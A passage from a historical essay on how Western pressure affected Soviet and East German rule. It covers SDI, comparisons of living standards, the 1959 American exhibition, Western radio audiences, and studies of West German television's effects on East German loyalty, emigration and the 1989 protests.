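Podvig wrote in 2013 that the cost of the arms race was "very far down" the Soviet leaders' list of concerns at the time of the Reykjavik summit, and that they mainly feared the nuclear build-up itself. Records from other collections make this doubtful. Shortly before the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that without an agreement the country faced a race "beyond our strength".

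Two days after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that an agreement would have helped the country's economic and social development, "and this is the main thing", according to working notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). But he also said the Americans were wrong to think they could exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race, and that the Politburo should leave defence spending alone. He may have been reassuring his colleagues. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the arms industry, complained at the same meeting of "a certain coolness" towards it.

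Gorbachev probably did fear the cost of a race in space, and this fear could have influenced him even if SDI did not increase Soviet spending. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to fear such a race, since their economy was already slowing and they had known for two decades that they were behind in computers. SDI added to the survival pressure on them, but for most of 1985 and 1986 it made arms cuts harder to agree on. The first treaty came after Gorbachev had stopped demanding limits on the programme. His admirers and Reagan's can both claim that as a victory, and the Soviet countermeasures are the main reason to think he acted from confidence rather than surrender.

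The scientists who advised Gorbachev deny that SDI played a large role. Velikhov called the claim that it did "a kind of a historic injustice", and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, called it "nonsense". Both had argued for years that SDI would not work, so they had reputations to protect. Sagdeev also admitted that the Soviet side had taken SDI too seriously: "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

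Defenders of SDI reply that American skill impressed Soviet leaders even though the weapons did not exist. A letter in Physics Today's *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* (2014) credits "American technical credibility" with helping to bring about Gorbachev's reforms as well as arms control. Von Hippel answers that Velikhov and his colleagues had convinced Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would defeat the shield. He adds that officials in Reagan's own administration held up arms talks for two years after reformers came to power in Moscow.

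In *Sword of Heat*, written around 2015, Gerold Yonas says that his programme had "no persuasive technical results" but still contributed to "the Soviet Union's demise", because Soviet leaders took it seriously and ruined their economy in the arms race. That argument depends on extra Soviet spending, and Podvig could not find any.

In the 2016 article, which cites Podvig, Yonas compares the idea of SDI toppling the Soviet Union to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. He now thinks the Cold War was ending on its own and that SDI prevented an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. He suggests that Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory" in Reykjavik because he feared that his own arms industry was about to launch Skif-DM. There is good evidence that Gorbachev feared the industry, but the launch was still seven months away.

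## What Soviet citizens learned of Western living standards

Comparison with Western living standards was the one form of outside pressure on Soviet rule in which ordinary people took part. Few could judge what an American laser might do, but millions could compare refrigerators. The government tried to prevent such comparisons by closing the country off from the West, but people still learned a good deal about life there, and the gap in living standards was very large.

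### The size of the gap

The most thorough Western attempt to compare Soviet and American consumption was *Consumption in the USSR* (1981), which Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards wrote for a committee of the US Congress. They estimated what the average person in each country consumed, from meat to medical care, and valued the totals at both Soviet and American prices. Soviet consumption of clothing, shoes and other soft goods was 32 percent of the American level in roubles and 48 percent in dollars. For their main results they used the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which in this case is 39 percent.

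One estimate put the overall Soviet consumption level at about a third of the American one in 1976. The summary of that work, quoted in Birman's *Personal Consumption in the USSR and the USA* (1989), gives the figure as "less than a third". Soviet consumption per head was roughly half the West German or French level, two-thirds of the Japanese and three-quarters of the Italian. In 1961 the party had promised the highest living standard in the world by 1980.

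The gap between Soviet and American living standards had narrowed in the 1960s and begun to widen again in the 1970s. Since 1960 Soviet consumers had gained most ground in food, clothing and household appliances. They had fallen further behind in housing, recreation, education and health, although the government advertised its free clinics and cheap flats.

Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, thought these results too favorable to the Soviet Union. He accepted that Schroeder and Edwards had to work with sparse and sometimes deliberately distorted Soviet statistics, but he also faulted their methods. He estimated Soviet consumption at 20 to 25 percent of the American level. He admitted that he first announced this figure on intuition and only later found the numbers to defend it, so it deserves some suspicion. He also doubted that the exact figure mattered much,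 because the lag was so great. Neither estimate accounts for the hours that Soviet shoppers spent in queues.

Life in the Soviet Union had nevertheless improved a great deal. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985), real consumption per head had grown by 3.4 percent a year since 1950, enough to triple it. A worker who remembered 1950 could feel well off, but still poor compared with people in Frankfurt. About 65 percent of Soviet households had a refrigerator in 1981. The quality of goods was often bad, and Soviet newspapers sometimes admitted it. In April 1979 the government newspaper *Izvestia* reported that Soviet vacuum cleaners were twenty years behind modern standards, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Nintil.

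### The American exhibition of 1959

The Soviet government itself agreed to one of the largest breaches of the country's isolation. Under an exchange agreement, the Soviet Union held an exhibition in New York in summer 1959, and the United States held one in Moscow's Sokolniki Park from 24 July to 4 September. *Hosting in the Heart of Moscow* (Cucuz, 2026) gives the Moscow attendance as 2.7 million. George Feifer, a guide at the exhibition, puts it at 3.2 million in an article for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, including the many people who got in over and under the fences.

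The American organisers of the 1959 exhibition in Moscow said publicly that they wanted to increase understanding between the two peoples. Their private guidance was to counter communist propaganda and undermine the regime by showing how freely goods and ideas moved in the United States. According to Reid's *American Art in Moscow 1959 and the Cold War Politics*, the plan was for visitors to covet what Americans had, from washing machines to artistic freedom, and demand it at home. The organisers put up four fully equipped kitchens, though one would have been enough, and let visitors use voting machines to choose their favourite exhibit.

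Visitors to the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow liked the cars best, according to the blog post *The American National Exhibition in Moscow 1959* (2011). The 22 cars on display were all 1959 models from Detroit. Visitors also waited up to two hours to question an IBM computer that held several thousand prepared answers about American life. Some of the most popular questions were about the price of American cigarettes, the nature of jazz and the meaning of "the American dream".

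On the opening day Khrushchev toured the exhibition with Richard Nixon, then the American vice president, and argued with him through interpreters about capitalism and communism. *Nixon vs. Khrushchev* (2015), published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, notes that this "Kitchen Debate" took place in several spots around the exhibition. Nixon cited the choice between makes of washing machine as an advantage of capitalism. Khrushchev predicted that the Soviet Union would catch up with the United States in seven years and wave as it passed.

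Visitors had reason to doubt what they saw. In his opening speech, reprinted by Lumen Learning, Nixon raised the question of how accurately the exhibition presented American life. The Soviet news agency TASS said that the model house was no more typical of American workers than the Taj Mahal was of textile workers in Bombay. Time's *Foreign Trade* (1959) gave the price of the house as $13,000 and said the Russians had "stewed" about it. Time's reporter was equally scornful of the Soviet goods on show in New York, including a refrigerator that looked twenty years old.

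Chunikhin (2019) explains in *Moscow, 1959* that the abstract paintings at that year's American exhibition in Moscow were meant to demonstrate artistic freedom. Reid found that visitors' comments about them were largely hostile, and she thinks historians have exaggerated the exhibition's part in the Soviet collapse. Moscow had already hosted a Picasso exhibition in 1956 and an international youth festival in 1957. Cucuz gives the American exhibition more credit, as one element in the gradual erosion of the Soviet government. But much of her evidence comes from the files of the agency that ran it, which are better at showing what American officials hoped for than what Soviet visitors thought.

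Similar exhibitions followed for three decades. Cucuz counts 23 in nine Soviet cities by 1991, while Aranaga (2009), in *50 Years Later*, counts 19 with more than 20 million visitors. After a farming exhibition toured six cities in 1978 and 1979, American officials described the visitors in a report to Washington, published by the U.S. State Department. They wrote that visitors wanted peace and more contact with Americans, and that they constantly compared the two countries out of a strong sense of competition. The comparisons often came from people who thought their country was behind but still wanted it to win, and such people do not usually change sides.

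### Foreign radio

Radio reached far more people than exhibitions did. The main stations were the Voice of America, the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty, which the United States funded to cover events inside the Soviet Union in the languages spoken there. The Soviet government began jamming the Voice of America and the BBC in 1948. It suspended this jamming when relations with the West improved, from 1963 to 1968 and again from 1973 until the Polish crisis of the early 1980s, and ended it in 1987. It jammed Radio Liberty continuously from the station's first day in March 1953 until November 1988. At the height of the Cold War, jamming cost considerably more than the broadcasts did.

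Eugene Parta, who directed Radio Liberty's audience research, could not run polls inside the Soviet Union, so his team interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. They then used a computer simulation developed at MIT to project the answers onto the whole population. Parta describes the method in a 2007 Hoover Institution study. The travellers were an unusual sample because the authorities had approved every one of them, but the results matched those from interviews with about 25,000 Jewish emigrants. Soviet archives later confirmed that the audiences had been large.

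Parta estimates that Western stations reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week between 1978 and 1990. In 1989 that meant more than 50 million people. His *Under the Radar* puts the share higher in cities, at about a third of adults. Maury Lisann, an earlier researcher, had estimated 40 to 60 million listeners from fragments in Soviet publications, according to the Hoover Institution study. Lisann also inferred that 20 to 30 percent of the population doubted every Soviet source of information.

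Jamming made listening harder but did not stop it. In a survey from the early 1980s, 51 percent of listeners said they tuned in less often since the government resumed jamming. The Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007), a chapter of the same study, compares 1980 with 1989, when no station was jammed. The weekly audience was about the same size in both years, but the average listener tuned in 3.4 times a week in 1989, up from 2.2 in 1980. Radio Liberty's weekly reach rose from 10 percent in 1988 to nearly 17 percent in the second half of 1989. Most of its new listeners came from other Western stations.

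These figures do not show that radio turned people against the regime, because the heaviest listeners were those whom Parta classed as liberals, and they might have held the same opinions without it. Party members listened about as much as everyone else. People tuned in mainly for news that the Soviet media left out, such as the war in Afghanistan or the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The Voice of America did broadcast about life in the United States, but its listeners could not see how Americans lived. East Germans were better placed in this respect, since many of them could watch West German television.

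Weekly listening to all Western stations also fell, from 25.6 percent of adults in 1985 to 18.9 percent in 1986, as Soviet newspapers and television became livelier under Gorbachev. Parta suspects that Soviet officials saw a similar fall in their own secret polls and concluded that they could safely stop jamming the broadcasts. If so, they were wrong, because the audience recovered.

Parta found one subject on which Western radio had great difficulty persuading people, the independent Polish trade union Solidarity. Soviet media presented the unrest in Poland as a threat to the Soviet Union, and many listeners believed this. Two outside pressures on the government, the threat to its survival and citizens' comparisons with the West, worked against each other here. People who feared the West as an enemy were less inclined to take its side in other matters, so the threat gave the government an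 extra defence against those comparisons.

The Hoover Institution reports that after the failed coup of August 1991, Russian president Boris Yeltsin said that "almost every family in Russia listens to Radio Liberty". Parta estimated that 15 or 16 percent of Soviet adults had listened each week over the previous two years. Yeltsin was thanking an ally just after a crisis in which people had urgently wanted news.

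### Travel, imported goods and films

Soviet soldiers were the first large group of citizens to see foreign homes for themselves. In 1945 the Red Army marched through East Prussia, Austria and Hungary, where many peasant soldiers saw farmhouses better equipped than any in their own villages. Stalin's government responded with a campaign against admiration for the West, and soon afterwards it began jamming foreign radio.

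Later travellers had to be vetted at work and by party officials, and they usually went in groups. The authorities generally considered an application to visit a capitalist country only if the person had already behaved well on a trip to a socialist one. A hostile U.S. Senate publication of about 1960 claimed that Soviet citizens who reached the United States on official exchanges were expected to report on it unfavourably, and accused them of writing articles to "crush any spark of desire" for an American life.

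Eastern Europe was easier to visit than the West. Schroeder and Edwards found that consumers in most of the allied countries were better off than Soviet ones. A tourist from a provincial Soviet city could come home from Budapest or Prague with shoes that no shop at home sold. Hungary was an ally, not a rival, so envy of its shops falls outside external discipline as defined here. Hungarians also had better shops under one-party rule, so a Soviet visitor could reasonably conclude that the Soviet system needed repair rather than replacement.

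Foreign goods reached Soviet citizens who never travelled abroad. Shoppers queued for Polish cosmetics, Czech shoes and Yugoslav furniture, and black-market traders bought jeans from Western tourists. The state's Beriozka shops sold imports and scarce Soviet goods for foreign currency or for certificates that Soviet citizens could earn by working abroad, but not for ordinary roubles. Passers-by could see from this that the government valued foreign money more than its own.

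Films let Soviet citizens see the Western living standards that radio could only describe. Soviet cinemas showed a selection of Western films, chosen in part because they criticised capitalism, but audiences noticed the signs of prosperity in them. According to an often-told story, which may be embellished, Soviet officials released *The Grapes of Wrath*, about destitute American farmers in the 1930s, and withdrew it when viewers remarked that even these paupers owned a truck. The poet Joseph Brodsky made a similar point about the influence of Western films when he wrote that the Tarzan films did more to free people from Stalinism than Khrushchev's speeches had.

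### Yeltsin in Houston

In September 1989 Yeltsin visited the United States as a member of the Soviet parliament. After touring the Johnson Space Center in Houston, he made an unplanned stop at Randall's, a nearby supermarket. He asked customers what they spent on food, and asked the manager how many products the store carried and whether running it required special training. He told his companions that not even the Politburo had so much choice.

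In his memoir *Against the Grain* (1990), Yeltsin wrote that the sight of the shelves made him feel "sick with despair for the Soviet people". His aide Lev Sukhanov remembered that Yeltsin sat for a long time with his head in his hands on the flight out of Houston. Sukhanov believed that Yeltsin lost what remained of his faith in communism then.

Yeltsin had run the party in the industrial region of Sverdlovsk and then in Moscow, and had been a junior member of the Politburo. Unlike ordinary citizens, such officials had access to special food supplies and confidential reports, and he must have read that Americans ate better. Even so, the shop shocked him. Soviet isolation seems to have affected even senior officials, who knew the statistics but had no picture of an ordinary American shop. The pressure leaders feel from comparison with another country may depend a good deal on whether they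 see that country in person.

The visit did not start his quarrel with the party leadership, because he had already attacked it in October 1987 and lost his Moscow post for doing so. He was also writing for voters, and despair on behalf of Soviet shoppers suited his campaign. He stayed in the party until July 1990. At most, the visit may have led him to doubt that the system he had wanted to clean up could be mended. He was popular because he had attacked the party elite's special shops and official cars, privileges that Muscovites could compare with their own lives without knowing how Americans lived.

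### Whether knowledge became discontent

Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, argues in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) that people can admire foreign goods without wanting a foreign system. The book is about people who came of age between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, whom he calls the last Soviet generation. He collected diaries, letters and interviews from people who taped British rock music, wore jeans when they could get them and displayed empty Western beer cans on their shelves. Some were also organisers in the Komsomol, the party's youth league, and arranged rock concerts and political lectures in the same week. One young man whose letters Yurchak quotes loved Western rock and sincerely believed in communism.

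Soviet admirers of the West pictured what Yurchak calls the "Imaginary West". They built it at home out of songs, labels and translated novels, and few of them expected ever to visit the real one. The state had helped by teaching foreign languages, selling short-wave radios and praising some foreign culture as progressive. It condemned the rest as bourgeois, but people decided for themselves which was which. Many of them valued equality, education and secure work, and considered these values Soviet. They voted for resolutions at meetings without listening to them.

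Yurchak's evidence is limited because much of it comes from educated people in large cities, and he conducted most of the interviews in the 1990s, when nostalgia for Soviet security was common. His account also gives reason to think that comparison with the West did some damage. People who voted for resolutions without listening to them did not threaten the party, but they would not defend it either. Yurchak thinks this is why almost nobody expected the collapse, yet so many were not surprised when it came.

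The Soviet Interview Project, led by the economist James Millar, questioned nearly 2,800 recent Soviet émigrés to the United States, who could speak freely. Most said they had been fairly satisfied with their jobs, housing and standard of living in their last normal years in the Soviet Union, though not with the supply of goods in the shops. Many still approved of state medical care. One would expect people who chose to emigrate to be more critical than those who stayed, so this is rather strong evidence that the gap with Western living standards did not make life seem intolerable. However, most of the émigrés were Jewish, and many had left because of discrimination or to join relatives, so their complaints may have had less to do with the supply of goods than other people's did.

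Millar and his colleagues also found that the young and well educated were the least satisfied, although they were far from the worst off. Parta's radio listeners were also disproportionately urban and educated. Better information may have made educated people discontented, but they may equally have expected more of their careers or resented censorship. The surveys are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

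For many people, comparison with their neighbours mattered more than comparison with the West. The Wilson Quarterly describes a survey that asked émigrés who had been living on less than 70 roubles a head how their lives had compared with those of other Soviet citizens. A family in a shared flat knew exactly which neighbours had jumped the housing queue, but had a vaguer idea of life in Houston.

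Soviet officials answered unfavourable comparisons, with some justification, by pointing to housing and jobs. In the model kitchen in 1959, Khrushchev told Nixon that a Soviet citizen had a right to housing by birth, whereas an American without a dollar had the right to sleep on the pavement. The 1977 constitution guaranteed work and housing. Rents took a few percent of a family's income, and open unemployment hardly existed, while in late 1982 more than a tenth of the American workforce was unemployed. Soviet television covered American unemployment, homelessness and racism thoroughly, and much of this coverage was true.

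But the reply drew attention to housing and health, where Schroeder and Edwards found the Soviet Union losing ground. A right to a flat was worth less to a couple who had waited ten years for one in a room at her parents' home. Job security was real, however, and millions of people missed it in the 1990s.

### How the leaders responded

Soviet governments spent money on consumers, partly with foreign comparisons in mind. In 1966 the government agreed with the Italian firm Fiat to build a car factory on the Volga, which began producing a version of the Fiat 124 in 1970. Pepsi, which Khrushchev had drunk in front of photographers at the 1959 exhibition, went on sale from a Soviet bottling plant in 1974. The five-year plan for 1971 to 1975 was the first to promise that consumer goods would grow faster than heavy industry, but because of poor harvests and old habits, heavy industry again grew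 faster.

Fear of unrest at home probably shaped Soviet food policy more than envy of the West did. In June 1962 the government raised the price of meat by about 30 percent, and workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike. Troops shot and killed more than twenty people. For nearly three decades afterwards the leadership kept the state price of meat unchanged, at an enormous cost in subsidies, and bought foreign grain to feed the cattle. In December 1970, strikes over food prices brought down the Polish party leader, which gave Moscow another reason for caution. Both groups of strikers were angry about the price of their own food, whether or not they knew how Americans ate.

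By the early 1980s the gap in living standards was widening and tens of millions of Soviet citizens listened to Western radio, so any heavy pressure on the leadership from foreign comparisons should have been visible. The CIA's *USSR*, a 1983 paper on consumer policy, found no sign of it. Yuri Andropov, then party leader, had little room to help consumers without taking money from defence or industrial investment, and the CIA's analysts thought he did not regard a rapid improvement as urgent.

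In December 1987 Gorbachev let Reagan tell readers of *Izvestia* that their living standard was a third of the American one. The figure came from the CIA's research, and Birman thought it much too high. A congressional study quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1988 found that the armed forces were giving up money, managers and manufacturing capacity to Gorbachev's economic programme, and that military needs no longer had "overriding primacy". But the programme gave priority to machine-building, and when the price of oil fell in 1986 the government saved foreign currency by importing fewer consumer goods. The economist Nikolai Shmelev urged it to borrow abroad and fill the shops with imports. By the summer of 1989, a few weeks before Yeltsin visited the Randall's supermarket, Soviet coal miners were on strike and demanding soap, among other things.

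## West German television in East Germany

Surveys of Soviet radio listeners cannot show whether knowledge of the West made people disloyal, because people chose whether to listen. East Germany allows a better test. Most East Germans could watch West German television at home, but hills or distance kept the signal out of some areas. Researchers can compare people who lived under the same government and had the same kinds of schools and shops, but who saw very different amounts of Western life on television.

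### Who could watch

West German broadcasters had powerful transmitters along the border and in West Berlin. Their programmes reached almost all of East Germany except its north-eastern corner and most of the Dresden district in the south-east, which East Germans nicknamed the "valley of the clueless". In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni modelled how the signal travelled over the terrain and estimated that about a tenth of the population had no reception.

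To stop people watching Western television, party youth squads tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west after the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but this was so unpopular that the authorities soon gave up. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched Western channels. They saw detailed reports on East German politics, as well as game shows, advertisements and series about rich people. The programmes were in their own language, and they could see Western kitchens and cars. So if comparison with the West weakened communist rule anywhere, it should have done so in East Germany.

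### Viewers and the regime

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research carried out between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Wall fell. The institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the other seven districts, where 65 percent said they watched it daily.

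A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts, using a method that in its simplest form is:

Effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share who watched elsewhere − share who watched in Dresden)

About 98 percent of respondents elsewhere in East Germany watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32 percent in Dresden. Suppose that support for the regime was 0.14 points higher elsewhere, on a scale from 1 to 4, and that television caused the whole gap. The average effect on the 66 percent of people whose viewing depended on where they lived would then be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.2 points.

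The method works only if Dresden did not differ in any other way that affected loyalty. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual about it on 24 measures, including housing, crime and pollution, and its people had voted much like other East Germans in the reasonably free elections of 1946. Few people could have moved to get West German television, since the average East German moved to another county about once in a lifetime.

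The survey asked people whether they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt closely attached to East Germany and thought that those in power acted in line with their own views. On all three questions, watching West German television made people more favourable to the regime, by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale after adjustments for age, sex and parents' occupations. That is roughly equivalent to one viewer in every four or five moving up one answer, for example from "largely agree" to "fully agree". Kern and Hainmueller report an increase of 11 to 15 percent, apparently counting the lowest answer as zero. With the 1-to-4 numbering in their tables, the increase would be 7 to 9 percent.

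The answers may not have been honest. The institute collected unmarked questionnaires in a sealed urn, but party officials had approved the questions, and 78 percent of respondents said they felt attached to East Germany, which ceased to exist within two years. Dishonesty would distort the comparison only if people with and without Western television lied to different degrees. Kern and Hainmueller checked for regional differences by comparing Dresden with each of the other districts, and the results were much the same. They also found a similar effect in a 1984 survey, including when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a town in the north-east that mostly lacked reception.

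Applications to leave the country were a more reliable sign of discontent, because an applicant could lose a job or face prosecution. The table gives new applications for exit visas in 1988.

| District | Western television | Applications per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden | Mostly none | 16.4 |
| East Berlin | Yes | 11.8 |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt | Yes | 9.8 |
| Leipzig | Yes | 7.9 |
| Erfurt | Yes | 5.0 |
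| Cottbus | Yes | 3.5 |
| Magdeburg | Yes | 2.8 |
| Schwerin | Yes | 2.4 |

Dresden had the highest application rate, but East Berlin's was almost five times Schwerin's even though both had good reception, so factors other than reception mattered a great deal. A comparison of counties within the Dresden district is more convincing, though it covers only 16 of them. From 1985 to 1988, the counties without reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year, and those with full or partial reception averaged 2.82.

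Local officials also reported that West German television made people more content. In Weissenberg, a town with poor reception, residents illegally put up a satellite dish. When the postal authorities ordered them to take it down, the mayor and local party officials objected that people were "much more content" and that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn the application. The mayor wanted to keep the dish, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But in August 1988 the East German Politburo legalised almost all private dishes, giving way to public demand for the class enemy's television even though it did not depend on votes.

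### Calmer viewers who wanted more

Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations. The first was that West German news might have made East Germany look better by showing unemployment, crime and drug abuse in the West. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but that result could be due to chance. The second was that Western programmes made evenings less dull in East German towns, which had few restaurants, clubs or cinemas. The effect on satisfaction with leisure was more than twice as large, at 0.40 points, and statistically significant.

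The same programmes also made people want more. Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen*, used the same 1988–89 survey to study material aspirations, such as how much people wanted a house, land or an expensive car. The chance of having strong material aspirations rose from 9 percent for someone who never watched Western television to 14 percent for a daily viewer. They found no regional difference in the incomes people wanted in surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western television, which suggests that television caused the later difference.

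Hyll and Schneider draw on research in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they want. By that theory, viewers with stronger wants should have been less content, but Kern and Hainmueller found viewers of Western television more loyal. The two findings are compatible because they concern different feelings. Someone can enjoy a Western series and want the car in it without blaming the government for their not having one, especially if nobody nearby has one either. Even among daily viewers, only about one in seven expressed strong material wants.

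Bursztyn and Cantoni studied what East Germans bought once they had a choice, using spending surveys covering 9,305 East German households in 1993, three years after reunification. Households in areas that had received Western television did not spend more in total, save less or borrow more than those in areas without reception, but they bought somewhat different things. They spent about 1.5 percent more on a type of product for each extra minute a day that the main West German channel had advertised it in the 1980s. For toothpaste, soap and similar goods, which took up 17.9 percent of advertising time, the difference was about 4.4 percent. By 1998 the pattern had disappeared.

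Bursztyn and Cantoni take their result as evidence against the idea that advertising raises people's overall desire to consume. This fits poorly with Hyll and Schneider's finding, but income limits what a household spends much more tightly than what it wants. East Germans without reception had also had three years to catch up on Western television by the time of the first survey. When Bursztyn and Cantoni left out food and drink, the largest category, the estimated effect of advertising grew but was no longer statistically significant.

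### Where Western contact did harm the regime

Later studies suggest that West German news could hurt the government even if the entertainment helped it. Poliscidata's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* summarises a study of 1989, when state television played down the flight of thousands of East Germans to the West. The study combined state television's own weekly approval surveys with daily records of West German news coverage. People who could compare state television with Western news turned against the censorship. Hartmann, in a doctoral dissertation based on the same differences in reception, finds that Western reports on pollution increased viewers' concern about it and affected whether they joined environmental groups. Neither finding refutes Kern and Hainmueller, who measured the net effect of all programmes on young people in a fairly quiet year. But that effect could change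 when news became more important than entertainment.

Personal contact seems to have been more damaging to the regime than television. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it kept tighter travel restrictions in some districts than in others. In *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of the boundaries between these districts, where people should have been alike in most other respects. He found more protest and less electoral support for the regime where West Germans could visit more freely. Unlike a television series about millionaires, a visiting relative could answer questions and describe ordinary wages.

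All these studies compare one part of East Germany with another, so they cannot detect an effect that reached the whole country. People in Dresden also had Western relatives, radio sets and neighbours who had been to Berlin. They knew that West Germans were richer, and because they could not see the West on television, they may even have imagined it as better than it was. The government borrowed heavily abroad to keep up living standards throughout the country, including in Dresden. If it did so because its citizens were comparing themselves with West Germans, the comparison had a large effect that no study of reception could find.

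### Protest and escape in 1989

In autumn 1989 mass demonstrations brought down the East German government. In *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) found that counties with West German television reception were no more likely to have protests than counties without it. This counts against the common explanation that West German television spread the news of each successful protest, so that people elsewhere dared to join in. The study used police, secret police and published records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) that they allowed for more than 20 other differences between counties, such as living conditions and social ties. The result was the same for the weeks before and after the Wall opened,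 and for the first protest in each county.

The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reported that an earlier paper by Kern had reached the same conclusion. Kern is an author of three of these studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. The result also does not show how news reached people. If a Leipzig resident saw a protest on Western television and telephoned a friend in Dresden about it, television would have helped spread the protest to both cities, but the comparison would show no effect.

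The economist Albert Hirschman attributed the revolution more to emigration than to information. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he had argued that people can respond to a failing firm or state by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. The two tend to work against each other, because those who leave are often the ones who would have complained most effectively.

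Until 1961, discontented East Germans could take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city. Those who left were disproportionately young and skilled, so the government lost doctors and engineers as well as critics. The Berlin Wall closed the last easy way out, and at least 140 people died there over the next 28 years. It did little to stop East Germans from comparing their country with the West, since they could still watch West German television every evening, but the regime survived for almost three decades after the Wall was built.

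Hirschman (1993) acknowledges in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that emigration and protest grew together in 1989. This contradicted his model, as the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack had pointed out. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans on holiday in Hungary went west. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. West Germany treated all of them as citizens, so they could settle there.

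The departure of East Germans for the West alarmed people who wanted to stay. At demonstrations in Leipzig some marchers shouted "We want out", and others began to answer "We're staying here". Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in 1992 gave the second slogan several meanings, including "You won't get rid of us". For years the government had been able to weaken the opposition by letting its critics go west. People who refused to leave were harder to deal with, and the empty places at work showed everyone else that something was badly wrong.

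Dresden, with little Western television, was at the centre of these events. In early October trains carrying refugees from Prague passed through the city, and crowds fought the police at the station for a chance to board. The government suspended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, which turned would-be emigrants into demonstrators. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that this kind of constrained exit helps to produce collective protest, because people who see others leave but cannot leave themselves have a much stronger need to organise than people who can leave easily. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, also treats the interaction between emigration and protest as central to the revolution.

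Most East Germans had watched Western television for some fifteen years or more without a mass revolt, but the government lost control within weeks of Hungary opening its border. This timing suggests that the chance to escape mattered more than comparison with the West, but it does not prove it. East Germans wanted to leave partly because they knew how people lived in the West. Soviet policy had also changed, and Soviet troops, who had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, stayed in their barracks.

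### The Soviet Union without either

Soviet citizens could not receive Western television, except in places such as northern Estonia, where people could pick up Finnish channels, and the Soviet Union had no rich Russian-speaking neighbour. Their nearest equivalent was foreign radio, which they listened to mainly for news. Western entertainment therefore probably comforted Soviet citizens less than it did East Germans, while uncensored news may have affected them more. The East German results do not show which effect mattered more.

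The East German evidence gives a reason to distrust simple comparisons of Soviet radio listeners with non-listeners. In Kern and Hainmueller's data, viewers and non-viewers of West German television looked about equally loyal to the regime until the analysis accounted for who chose to watch. After that adjustment, watching appeared to increase loyalty. A similar error in the Soviet radio surveys would make the broadcasts look more subversive than they were.

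Leaving was also far harder for Soviet citizens than for East Germans. The Soviet government let some Jews, ethnic Germans and Armenians emigrate, in numbers that rose and fell with relations with the West. But no foreign country offered citizenship to the whole Soviet population, as West Germany did to East Germans, including those who escaped through Hungary. Soviet leaders therefore did not face the combination of mass emigration and protest that brought down the East German government.

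## How far rivalry explains the Soviet retreat of 1985 to 1991

Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet leadership withdrew its army from Afghanistan, gave up its European allies, allowed contested elections and finally lost the country, though no mass emigration had forced it to change course. Cutting military and foreign commitments, which scholars call retrenchment, is different from loosening censorship at home, and neither has to end in collapse, though people often treat all three as a single retreat. Rivalry with the West contributed more to some of these events than to others.

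### How rulers had reacted to earlier pressure

Gorbachev's predecessors had lived with foreign rivals for decades. The table compares their responses with those of the East German government.

| Pressure | What reached the rulers | How fast they acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of war, 1927–41 | Warnings of invasion, many of them false | Within about two years | Forced industrialisation and mass repression |
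| Lag in computers, 1960s | Files comparing Soviet and American output | After several years | Copied IBM and kept central planning |
| Arms race, 1960s to 1980s | New American weapons | Continuously | Matched or exceeded American forces |
| SDI, from 1983 | A speech and a research programme | After about two years | Funded mostly older projects, then cheap countermeasures |
| Soviet citizens' comparisons with the West | Complaints and secret polls | Slowly, if at all | Jammed radio, limited travel, spent a little more on consumers |
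| Emigration from East Germany | Empty workplaces | After years in 1961, within weeks in 1989 | Built the Wall, then lost control |

Leaders spent the most when responding to military threats. When they learned that the country was behind in some field, they usually issued a decree and carried it out only as far as they could without changing how the economy worked. They could largely ignore citizens who envied the West, unless those citizens were able to leave. The party did not loosen its hold on power in response to rivalry in any of the Soviet cases, so anyone who thinks rivalry explains the retreat has to explain why it had a different effect after 1985.

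### The argument from economic decline

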